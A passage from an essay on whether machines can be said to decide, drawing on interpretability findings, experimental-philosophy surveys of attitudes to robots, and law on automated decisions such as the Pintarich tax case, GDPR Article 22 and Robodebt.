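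A realist can answer that each label implies predictions that can turn out to be wrong. If the direction is a propensity, a good reason against calling the tool should usually overcome it. If it is a decision, small considerations should no longer matter, and the model should have stopped looking for alternatives. Researchers can test which is true, and the result will not depend on the label they chose. The probe in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) already draws a similar distinction, sorting sentences of reasoning into those with no guess, a provisional guess and a final one.

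This reply answers the charge that the label is arbitrary, but it does not explain why resisting small considerations should be the mark of a decision. That explanation comes from a theory of deciding, which the experiment presupposes. Mele and Moor can learn from the experiments which features a network has, but they need such a theory to know which features deciding requires.

### Deciding in ways that people do not

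An internal criterion based on how people decide might also exclude systems that decide differently. Researchers in reinforcement learning used to define planning as the use of an explicit model of the environment. By that definition the Sokoban network could not plan, regardless of what anyone found inside it. Bush and colleagues required only that the network predict consequences in some way. They found that it extends many routes at once, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, a method few people would recognise from their own deliberation.

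The same question arises for the work on language models. Gurnee and colleagues took the idea of a workspace from a theory of the brain, in which information becomes conscious when many specialised processes can use it. In the brain, this involves signals that travel back and forth in loops. A language model passes its activations through the layers in one direction for each piece of text, so a criterion that required loops within the network would rule it out. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache, who wrote *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), discussed the findings with Anthropic during the research. Gurnee and colleagues claim only that the model shares some of the workspace's functions, and they take no position on whether it has experiences. The state controls the answer without loops, and that control is what matters for the choice between A and B.

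Describing each feature by what it does avoids this kind of bias. But requiring a comparison may still exclude too much, as it does with Holton's fire-fighters. The chess network may also manage without one in easy positions, where it doesn't need to look ahead. Anyone who says that the fire-fighter decides cannot deny that the network does just because researchers find no comparison inside it. They would need to point to something else the fire-fighter has, such as an intention that lasts until the fire is out.

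## When ordinary speakers say that a machine decides

Researchers can look inside a network to find out whether it compares its options, but that won't tell them whether a system has to compare options to count as deciding. The answer depends partly on what "decide" means, and one way to learn that is to ask ordinary speakers. Psychologists and philosophers have run many experiments on how people describe machines, though most have been about concepts close to deciding, such as intentions, knowledge or free will.

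### Whether a decider has to feel anything

Eddy Nahmias, Corey Hill Allen and Bradley Loveall report two experiments in *When Do Robots Have Free Will?*, a chapter of Feltz, Missal and Sims's *Free Will, Causality, and Neuroscience* (2020). In the first, 324 students read about the behaviour of either humans or future robots that look, talk and act just like them. One character, Ryan, stands in a supermarket aisle for a minute holding two boxes of cereal, then puts one back and the other in the cart.

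The students rated statements about the robots or humans from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The free-will score combined eight statements, including that the robots "can make choices" and have control over their actions. The reasoning score combined six others, including that the robots plan, can deliberate and can imagine alternatives. The statement about choices is the closest to deciding, but the chapter gives results only for whole scores. The reasoning score covers abilities close to Moor's broad sense of deciding, which includes finding and weighing options.

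Students gave the robots much lower scores than the humans on both, although the robots behaved exactly as the humans did. The robots' averages were near the middle of the scale.

In the second experiment, with 278 students, Nahmias and colleagues left out Ryan and the other characters. They told some students that the robots really feel pain, see colours and have emotions, and told the rest that the robots only appear to. The free-will score was 0.31 points higher for the conscious robots, which is barely significant. To compare this with the first experiment, one can express both differences in standard deviations, a measure of how widely the answers are spread:

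$$d = t\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}}$$

Here $t$ is the reported test statistic, and $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the group sizes. In the first experiment, 211 students rated robots and 113 rated humans, and $t$ was 12.62, so being human rather than a robot made a difference of about 1.5 standard deviations. In the second, the groups had about 139 students each and $t$ was 2.00, so being conscious made a difference of only about 0.24 standard deviations.

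The reasoning score did not differ significantly between conscious and non-conscious robots. This suggests that people don't think planning and deliberating require consciousness, but the evidence is weak. An experiment of this size would miss an effect as small as the one on free will about half the time. Many students also seem not to have believed what they read. Those who read that the robots have real sensations rated them only 0.91 points higher on having sensations.

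The students' ratings of the robots' emotions statistically accounted for the whole effect of the robots' being conscious on ratings of their free will, while ratings of sensations such as smells and sounds did not help explain it. Nahmias and colleagues propose that a free agent must care about its choices, and that nothing can matter to a creature with no feelings. However, they varied only whether the robots were conscious, not which feelings the robots had, so students already inclined to grant robots free will may also have been inclined to grant them emotions.

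Shepherd had found a larger role for consciousness in an earlier experiment. Participants read about a humanoid robot, Sal, who finds a wallet and either steals it or returns it. They tended to call Sal free and responsible if the story described such robots as conscious, and not otherwise. But the story also said that the non-conscious robots "do not consciously deliberate about what to do". Some participants may have taken this to mean that Sal does not deliberate at all, which would be a reason to deny that Sal chose freely even if consciousness did not matter.

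In both experiments, Nahmias and colleagues also varied whether the robots learned from experience or came with all the information they needed to behave appropriately in any situation. The second kind sounds rather like Block's machine, which looks up every reply in a table. The difference had no significant effect on any score. Nahmias and colleagues suggest that people may already think of all robots as programmed in advance, and that a few sentences can't easily change this. The descriptions also don't make clear whether the programmers stored finished actions or only facts for the robot to reason with.

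### Choosing between a mechanical and a mental description

In *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?*, Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues (2019) showed 106 Italian speakers 34 stories about iCub, a humanoid robot, each told in three photographs. Below the photographs were two explanations of the robot's behaviour. One was mechanical, referring for example to calibration or a malfunction, and the other referred to a mental state such as desire or curiosity. Participants moved a slider towards the explanation they found more plausible, on a scale from 0 (completely mechanical) to 100 (completely mental).

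The average was 40.73, slightly on the mechanical side. The averages for the 34 individual stories ranged from 10 to 78, and nine were above 50. The answers tended towards the two ends of the scale, so the overall average does not mean that most people were undecided.

Marchesi and colleagues concluded that the number of humans in a story did not explain the variation. Their analysis tested whether people who gave high scores to one story with a human in it also gave high scores to the others, not whether such stories scored higher on average. The 11 stories with one human averaged 54, while the 21 in which the robot was alone averaged 35. The stories differed in other ways too, so the human's presence may not be the cause. The difference is still a reason to be careful with experiments that show a machine by itself or only in conversation.

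The slider measures which explanation participants find more plausible, not whether they think the robot decides or has a mind. Someone could believe both explanations, or neither, and still find one more plausible. Marchesi and colleagues say that participants may only have treated the robot *as if* it had mental states. They also tried a version with a human in place of the robot, but participants found the task very strange and thought the person seemed robotic. Without a usable human comparison, it is hard to say how high a score would show that participants were describing the robot as people describe each other.

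In *The Intentional Stance Test-2* (2021), Spatola, Marchesi and Wykowska refined the questionnaire and checked in two studies that it reliably measures people's tendency to adopt the intentional stance. *Intentional Mindset Toward Robots* points out two further limits of the original questionnaire: it shows only one type of robot, and people judge pictures of the robot without ever interacting with it.

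### Meaning it literally

A driver who says that her satnav wants her to turn left is speaking figuratively, and she would be puzzled if someone asked how long it had wanted this. If she says that it has decided on the motorway route, she may also be speaking figuratively, or she may mean literally that it selected one route, which is Moor's narrow sense, or that it compared several routes and selected the best. She could agree on a questionnaire that the satnav "decided" whichever of these three things she meant.

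In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) tried to separate literal from figurative answers. Their 513 participants each read a version of a story in which Jarvis manages a company's potato fields and uses a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis was a human employee, a subcontracting company, or a robot with artificial intelligence "which can make its own decisions". The versions also differed in whether Jarvis knew about the pollution, and in whether people fell ill or heavy rain prevented any harm. Participants did not have to judge whether the robot makes decisions, because they had already read that it does.

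Overall, participants' ratings of what Jarvis knew and wanted did not differ significantly whether Jarvis was a human, a company or a robot. They considered the action about equally wrong in all three cases, though they blamed the robot somewhat less.

Participants then saw four statements on one screen: that Jarvis knew he would pollute the groundwater, that he "knew" it (in inverted commas), that he had information that he would, and that he was aware that he would. Stuart and Kneer expected people who had been speaking figuratively about the robot to prefer the more cautious wordings, but preferences among the four did not vary significantly with the type of agent. Stuart and Kneer concluded that people really attribute knowledge to such robots and are mistaken to do so, because machines do not yet have minds. In their view, people correctly see that a robot pursues goals, take the intentional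 stance towards it, and then go on to credit it with mental states.

The test probably does not separate the two readings. Participants could agree with all four statements. They also accepted the version in inverted commas about as readily for the human employee, who can certainly know things literally, so they may not have noticed the inverted commas or seen any significance in them. And the story had already said "Jarvis knows this", so participants may have agreed only that this was true in the story, as readers of a fairy tale might agree that a teapot was angry.

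Another way to separate literal from figurative answers is to ask people directly whether a machine has a mind. Stuart and Kneer describe research by Banks in which about 60 per cent of participants said that a particular robot had no mind. Yet in standard tests of how people understand others' thoughts, participants credited robots and humans equally with mental states when the two behaved alike. These results are consistent with people often describing robots' mental states figuratively, although some may think that a thing can have beliefs without having a mind. Marchesi and colleagues mention an experiment in which people explained a robot's behaviour and a person's in similar mental terms, but were less confident about the robot.

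*Intentional Mindset Toward Robots* recommends measuring reaction times and brain activity, which do not depend on what people say about their own attitudes. Such measures could show how readily people think of a robot in mental terms, but not whether they mean those terms literally. People immediately understand the sentence "prices have fallen", for example, without thinking that anything has physically dropped.

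The inferences people draw from a word are a better guide to whether they mean it literally. In another experiment that Stuart and Kneer review, participants who blamed a robot heavily cited its thoughts, its intentions and its capacity to make choices, the same reasons given by those who blamed a human. A merely figurative capacity to choose would be a strange reason to blame a robot. Researchers could study deciding in the same way, by asking participants who agree that a satnav decided on the motorway whether it must have considered another route and whether it could still change its mind.

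Stuart and Kneer's participants blamed the robot less when people fell ill than when the rain prevented any harm. Stuart and Kneer suggest that after real harm, people look for a human to hold responsible. When the robot knew about the pollution and people fell ill, participants also attributed less knowledge to it than to the human employee, though this was one of many comparisons and may be a chance result. If the difference is real, what people say about a robot's state of mind depends partly on whom they want to blame.

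### Surveys about existing systems

The experiments described so far used imaginary robots or one research robot. Astobiza (2023), in *Do people believe that machines have minds and free will?*, used a self-driving car. Participants were asked "Did the autonomous vehicle act freely?" when John sat in the car without touching the steering wheel, and "Did John act freely?" when he touched it. They attributed free will to John more often than to the car. List cites this study as evidence that the public broadly rejects the idea that AI has free will, but it had only 25 participants. "Freely" can also mean "without interference", and in that sense a car acts freely when nobody touches the wheel.

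*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), an experiment with mock jurors, asks a more precise question. After judging imaginary cases, participants rated on scales from 0 to 100 how far the AI systems they actually use, such as ChatGPT, can "make plans and work towards goals" and "exercise self-control". The study averages the two ratings into an agency score, but keeping them separate would be better for studying whether people think machines decide. Someone who answers 90 for planning and 10 for self-control gets the same score as someone who answers 50 for both, although the first person has a much more definite view of what the system can do.

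Such answers are easy to influence. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) assigned 470 American adults without specialist knowledge of AI to watch one of three short videos about language models, or no video. The videos presented the models as machines, tools or companions, following Dennett's physical, design and intentional stances. They otherwise gave the same information, including how the models learn from data. Participants then rated the models on 40 mental capacities, including having intentions.

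People who saw the companion video gave higher ratings overall than the other groups. The machine and tool videos did not change these ratings, though they affected other attitudes, such as trust. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern nine months later with 604 people. The companion video changed what people believed about the models' minds, though it lasted less than five minutes and added no information about how the models work.

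### What usage can settle

How people use "decide" is evidence of what it means. If consciousness were part of its meaning, as being unmarried is part of the meaning of "bachelor", then "the robot decided, but it feels nothing" would be a contradiction. In a 2023 survey by the Sentience Institute, one in five American adults believed that some AI systems were sentient. Researchers could ask the others whether AI systems make decisions. If most said yes and meant it literally, consciousness could not be part of the word's ordinary meaning.

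In Nahmias and colleagues' second experiment, emotions seemed to matter for free will. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) found that people's moral judgements of machines became more like their judgements of humans when they saw more agency in the machines, but not when they saw more capacity for experience. Free will, moral judgement and deciding may each depend on different things, so results about one may not apply to the others.

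How people use the word "decide" cannot show what happens inside a machine. Chen and colleagues' participants gave different ratings to the same models, but watching a video had no effect on whether the models had intentions. At most, usage sets the standard for what counts as deciding, and someone still has to examine the machine to see whether it meets that standard.

List starts from common-sense distinctions, such as the one between a person who plans a crime and a sleepwalker who causes harm by accident. He derives his conditions for free will from these distinctions, then asks whether an AI system could meet them. On this approach, most people could be wrong about machines by their own standard. But the planner, unlike the sleepwalker, is fully conscious, weighs the options, forms an intention and can stop. Because these features usually occur together in people, the way we talk about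 people does not show which ones a machine would need.

If the current meaning of "decide" leaves open whether machines decide, people may settle the question by how they come to talk about machines. Suppose that in 2050 everyone says, and means literally, that software booking agents decide which flights to take. Some philosophers would say that the word had only changed its meaning. "Computer" once meant a person who calculated for a living, and applying the word to machines did not show that they were computers in that sense. Similarly, what people say in 2050 could be true in their sense of "decide" without showing that the agents decide in ours.

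Others would say that people in 2050 had given a new answer to the same question. "Calculate" arguably did not need a new meaning when people began to apply it to machines, because the machines got from numbers to their sum by a procedure, as people do. "Decide" could likewise keep its meaning, unlike "computer", which took on a new one.

We can tell the two cases apart by asking what would make people withdraw the word. If we heard that a colleague decided on the noon flight, and then learned that the airline had assigned her to it, we would no longer say that she decided. Suppose people in 2050 learned that a booking agent always takes the first flight on the list. If they then stopped saying that it decides, they would be applying something like our standard, and their view of other agents would answer our question. If they went on saying it however the agent worked, they would be using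 the word only in Moor's narrow sense, and their view would not answer our question.

The reason for a change in usage would matter too. If people started to say that machines decide, that would be a reason for us to change our answer now if they did so because researchers had found that networks compare possible moves, but not if they had only grown used to hearing about AI companions. Even someone who thinks that decisions depend on how interpreters judge them, as colours depend on how observers see them, could discount the second kind of change, since on that view only the judgements of well-informed interpreters count.

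## What courts have counted as a decision

Courts sometimes have to rule on whether a decision was made, even when ordinary usage doesn't settle the question, because someone's rights depend on the answer. In Australia, the question arose over a computer-generated letter that no official had read before it was sent.

### The letter to Joseph Pintarich

Joseph Pintarich filed his tax returns for 2010 to 2013 late. In November 2014, the Australian Taxation Office told him that he owed A\$1,156,787.72, including about \$821,000 in tax and \$335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the office to waive all the interest. The request went to Ian Celantano, an officer in Hobart. Celantano had the legal power to grant it, but he thought he didn't, because an internal policy limited officers of his rank to waiving \$75,000.

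The Federal Court of Australia's trial judgment, *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2017), describes a telephone call between Pintarich and Celantano that December. According to Celantano's note, Pintarich was to pay the tax of \$821,762.75 while the tax office considered the interest. Pintarich remembered Celantano telling him that if he paid by February, it would "all be over and done with". Pintarich asked for this in writing so that he could show his bank.

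Celantano typed some information into a template, and the resulting letter was sent from another location before he had seen it. In the letter, the tax office agreed to accept a "payout figure" of \$839,115.43, which included "an estimated general interest charge", by 30 January 2015. Celantano could not explain how the sentence about interest got into the letter. Relying on the letter, the bank lent Pintarich the money, and he paid on the last day.

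The sum was \$17,353 more than the tax and \$317,672 less than the total debt. If paying it settled the whole debt, the office had waived nearly all the interest. The trial judge, Justice Tracey, thought it more natural to read the sum as the tax plus the interest that would build up before the deadline. He seems to have been right about where the figure came from. The office later charged \$2,198 in interest for the week from 2 to 8 January, and at that rate the 53 days between the letter and the deadline would add about \$16,600. But the office did not tell Pintarich in the letter that he still owed the older interest, although the statements of account it sent him from 11 December onwards showed a growing balance.

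In May 2015, the office refused most of his request and gave him 14 days to pay \$344,604.90. He asked again, and in August, when the sum had grown to \$361,222.47, the office refused and told him it had issued the December letter in error. In May 2016, after a further request, it waived part of the interest. Pintarich asked the court to set this last decision aside, arguing that the office had already waived the interest in December 2014 and had no power to decide the matter again.

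### A mental process and an outward act

Justice Tracey dismissed the claim. He held that making a decision required "deliberation, assessment and/or analysis", and that Celantano had done none of this about the interest. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), two of the three appeal judges, Justices Moshinsky and Derrington, reached the same result, although they read the letter differently. They agreed with Pintarich that its natural meaning was that paying this sum would discharge the whole debt. But they held that a decision to waive interest needed both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an objective manifestation of that conclusion. The letter could meet the second requirement, but nobody had reached a conclusion to waive the interest.

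They took this test from an earlier case about a refugee tribunal. A tribunal member had signed his decision and handed it to the registry staff, and further submissions from the applicant arrived later that day. The court had to decide whether they came too late, which depended on whether the member's outward act had made his conclusion final. Nobody doubted that he had reached a conclusion, whereas in Pintarich's case the dispute was about whether anyone had.

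Justice Tracey's version of the test requires some weighing, which makes it close to Moor's broad sense of deciding. The appeal judges' version is closer to Mele's definition, in which a person can settle on something without deliberating. The case does not show which version the law requires, because Celantano had neither weighed the reasons for waiving the interest nor settled on waiving it.

The majority also accepted that their test might not apply to every issue. In a case from Western Australia, two organisations had each applied to the Shire of Broome to hold a polo tournament on the same beach on the same day. The court held that when the shire granted one application it also decided to refuse the other, even if nobody had thought about refusing it. The majority distinguished that case because it concerned the powers of a review body, but it still shows that judges sometimes find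 a decision without a separate mental process behind it.

They conceded that their ruling might seem unfair and might leave people unsure whether they could rely on official letters, but they thought such a mismatch would be rare. They also refused to let Pintarich argue that the letter had created a contract, or that the office could not go back on its word after he had relied on it, because he had raised these points only on appeal. Had he raised them earlier, he might have been able to hold the office to its letter without showing that the letter was a decision.

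### Justice Kerr's dissent

Justice Kerr, the third appeal judge, agreed with the majority about what the letter meant and accepted that a decision generally involves reaching a conclusion. But he denied that a general description could settle this case. In most disputes about official decisions, someone claims that an apparent decision is invalid, so judges explain what distinguishes valid decisions from invalid ones. Pintarich's case depended instead on what valid and invalid decisions have in common.

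Kerr argued that people can make a decision other than the one they intended. A court's order is a decision even if it doesn't express what the judge meant, which is why courts have a procedure for correcting slips. In his best hypothetical example, Celantano dictates a letter stating his real conclusion, a typist returns it with the wording of the December letter, and he signs and sends it without checking. Kerr thought that the tax office could not claim to have made no decision in that case, and he saw no difference between it and the actual one.

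Kerr would ask whether the official's conduct was within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand the outward act as a decision, rather than look for a matching mental process. The official's authority also matters, since people can safely ignore a tax demand from a dog catcher. But Celantano had authority, he was dealing with Pintarich's request, and he deliberately used a system designed for writing to taxpayers. The office also accepted that the part of the letter giving Pintarich time to pay was its decision, so Kerr found it artificial to deny that the rest was too.

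Kerr was also concerned that if agencies could disown a letter by pointing to what an official had been thinking, nobody could rely on one, including third parties such as Pintarich's bank. He expected such cases to become more common as agencies automated more of their work. He wrote that a complex decision without human mental processes had once been inconceivable but was "rapidly becoming unexceptional", and that the legal conception of a decision "cannot be static".

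I find the dissent more convincing about reliance than about machines. Kerr held that Celantano had expressed his own mental processes, however badly, by using the template, so he did not need to claim that the software had decided anything. His test resembles the view that decisions depend on interpreters as colours depend on observers, but he had a practical reason for it. People act on official letters, and the agency that sends a letter can check it more easily than the recipient can.

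Kerr also mentioned an argument that the tax office had chosen not to make. The office could have argued that it did make a decision in December 2014, but a legally defective one that it was free to replace. If that argument had succeeded, the office could have collected the interest without anyone having to define a decision.

### Software that does weigh the options

The software that produced the letter put information into standard sentences and, as far as the judgments show, did not weigh anything. Samuel's checkers program came much closer to deciding. A harder case would be software that read Pintarich's request, compared his reasons for paying late with the grounds for waiving interest, and selected the best-supported outcome. On Moor's account, it could make a decision in the broad sense.

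The majority's reasoning would probably still defeat Pintarich, for two reasons. First, a judge could read the word "mental" as excluding all machines or as covering any process that performs the same function, and the majority did not need to choose. Second, the legislation gives the power to waive interest to the Commissioner of Taxation, who had delegated it to particular officials, and the majority looked for a conclusion only among them. If Celantano's neighbour had studied the file and concluded that Pintarich should pay nothing more, that would not have been a decision to waive the interest either, because the neighbour had no power to waive it.

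The wording of the legislation is a further obstacle. In cases like this one, the Commissioner may waive interest only if "satisfied", for example, that special circumstances make the waiver fair and reasonable. Being satisfied sounds like a state of mind, so a computer could use this power only if the law treated something it did as equivalent to being satisfied.

Parliaments can deem a computer's output to be the decision of an official or agency, which means enacting that it counts as one in law. According to the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026), a system needs express legislative authority to make an administrative decision under Australian legislation. Kerr cited a law on business names under which a computer program's decisions count as the agency's. Huggins (2018), in *Automated Processes and Administrative Law*, reports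 a count of 29 provisions in 2017 that let computers make decisions on behalf of officials. By 2024 there were 46 such provisions, according to Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026), in *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*.

Brennan and colleagues commented on a 2026 bill about the national scheme that funds support for disabled people. As introduced, the bill would let the head of the scheme's agency use computer programs even where this involved exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement or forming a state of mind. They knew of no earlier Australian law that expressly allowed computers to make discretionary decisions. They contrasted such decisions with giving a benefit to everyone listed as a citizen in a database, which leaves nothing for a person or a computer to weigh.

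Moor could not use this bill to refute Baker, who denied that computers can form intentions. If parliament enacts that a program may form a state of mind, it changes what the agency may lawfully do with the program's output but not how the program works.

### Reform since 2018

The High Court refused to hear Pintarich's appeal in October 2018 because it had too little prospect of success. Huggins recounts that a tax office commissioner told a Senate committee that sending the letter in error was not a good look. Woellner (2020), in *It is a bad look*, thinks the office may have been right in law but was harsh to insist on the interest. The office had made the error, and limitations in its system had prevented Celantano from proofreading the final letter. Legalwise Seminars' *Automated ATO 'decision' letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails* warns that the office could now argue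 in other disputes, too, that a mental process was missing.

Pressure for reform came mainly from a much larger failure, the Robodebt scheme. Under it, the government wrongly assessed at least 450,000 people as owing it money, according to *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026). A royal commission found the scheme unlawful in 2023 and called on the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions. A public consultation by the Attorney-General's Department ended in January 2025, but the department was still consulting in September 2026.

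That month Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* reports that it would require transparency, human oversight and rights of review when the federal government automates decisions. The government was unlikely to support it. The government had amended its disability bill, and according to the Australian Department of Health's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026), the agency would have to publish details of certain automated arrangements at least seven days before they started.

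Robodebt's victims had reason to challenge what a system had produced, unlike Pintarich, who wanted to rely on the output in his case. Brennan and colleagues propose that people who want to challenge a decision affecting them should have the same right to external review when a computer made or materially influenced it as when a human made it. A court would then not have to settle whether the computer or an official had really decided.

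### Automated decisions in European and British law

The Australian judges asked what had gone on in an official's mind. European data-protection law focuses on the effects on the person. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One exception is when the person explicitly consents, but they can still ask for a human to intervene and can contest the decision.

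In Australia, the absence of human thought meant that Pintarich had no decision to rely on, whereas under Article 22 it is one of the conditions for protection.

In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union applied Article 22 of the GDPR to SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores (case C-634/21). A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked for details, SCHUFA explained its method only in outline, citing trade secrecy, and argued that its customers made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it to decide whether to make, carry out or end a contract with the person. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a loan.

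The court wanted to prevent a gap in people's protection. If only the lender counted as making a decision, an applicant might be unable to find out how the score was calculated, because the lender usually would not know and SCHUFA would have no duty to explain it.

This is a good reason for the ruling, but it means that whether a score counts as a decision depends on what happens after the calculation. Suppose one bank refuses 990 of every 1,000 applicants whose scores fall below a certain level, while another treats the score as a minor consideration and refuses half of them. SCHUFA's score would probably count as a decision for the first bank's applicants but not for the second's, although its computer did the same calculation for both. We can use the ruling to work out who has to explain a refusal, but not whether the software weighs options.

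In the United Kingdom, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with new provisions, under which a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether there was meaningful human involvement must consider, among other things, how far the decision depended on profiling, the use of personal data to assess or predict things about someone. A company presumably cannot avoid the rules by having an employee click "approve" on every result.

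An Australian tool for assessing older people's care shows why human involvement has to be meaningful. Human assessors took part, but according to Brennan and colleagues they had to accept the tool's results. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that the Senate has passed a bill that would require such tools to support assessors' professional judgement and not replace it.

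Judging whether someone was meaningfully involved probably also requires asking what they considered and whether they could have reached a different result. The Australian judges asked similar questions about Celantano, so the two approaches overlap more than they first appear to.

### The ability to decide and the power to decide

Moor's distinction between the ability and the power to make decisions explains much of what these courts were doing. For Moor, having the power means being in the appropriate situation and having the authority. Celantano had the power to waive the interest but thought he lacked it. Kerr's dog catcher may be able to work out what a taxpayer owes but has no power to demand it.

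A deeming law gives a computer power in this sense, or at least gives its output the legal force of an official's decision. It could do this even for a program that only looked up an answer in a table. Without such a law, a program that weighed every relevant consideration might have the ability to decide but not the power.

A ruling on whether something was a legal decision can be correct without showing what the software could do, because courts and parliaments may give a word a special meaning to allocate rights and responsibilities. The law treats companies as persons, for instance, so that they can own property and be sued, and nobody infers from this that companies have minds.

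The rulings still provide some evidence about the ordinary concept of a decision. The majority in Pintarich's case relied on a description of what making a decision generally involves, and Kerr accepted that description as fair. But the judges drew it from cases about human officials, who reach conclusions by mental processes. Those cases offer little guidance about a machine that reaches something like a conclusion in another way.

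### Who answers for the result

Robin Hill, in *Articulation of Decision Responsibility*, argues that programs only implement decisions that people have made elsewhere. If a program sells shares when they fall by a certain percentage, someone chose that percentage in advance. If a risk-scoring system "decides" that one offender is more likely than another to reoffend, it has given that offender a higher score based on factors that a company's staff selected and weighted. Hill worries that saying the machine decided confuses people about who is responsible and liable. She admits that accurate descriptions are clumsy, and the best short one she can find is "the result of the programmed assumptions is that X".

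Her account fits the tax office's letter well, since the software presumably only inserted a sentence someone had written for the template. It fits less well when the designers chose only the method. Samuel chose the terms of his scoring formula, but he never considered most of the positions his program would face. Hill says the designers of a trained network selected the examples it had to match. That choice may make them responsible for how the network treats a loan applicant, but it does not follow that they decided on the loan, just as a law school does not decide the cases its graduates later judge.

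Moor is just as concerned about responsibility, although he thinks computers do make decisions. He holds that they are causally but not legally or morally responsible for these decisions, and remarks that one cannot sue a computer. People who use one therefore have a continuing duty to ask how competent it is, how its competence has been shown, and why using it is better than using a person.

He does not think people must always be able to override the computer. If computers drove cars much more safely than people, and accidents soared whenever people overrode them, he thinks there would be a strong case for preventing people from doing so. If he is right, lawmakers should check whether a human override improves the results before requiring one for every automated decision.

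Hill's worry about the public is reasonable, since participants in the experiments on blame did hold robots partly responsible. But Pintarich's case shows that organisations can also avoid responsibility by denying that a decision was made. The tax office claimed that nobody had decided, rather than that its computer had, and so it escaped being bound by a letter sent in its name. On Hill's account, we should look for the person whose decision the software implemented, but whoever wrote the template had presumably never heard of Pintarich, and Celantano had not reached a conclusion about the interest.

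People in Pintarich's position need a rule about who is responsible for what a system produces, whether or not anyone says that the system decided. Brennan and colleagues recommend that if the disability scheme's legislation lets computers decide, it should make clear which officials are legally responsible. Kerr thought the law should also bind an agency by its letters. The agency would then have to honour an unread letter whether a typist or a computer made the mistake.
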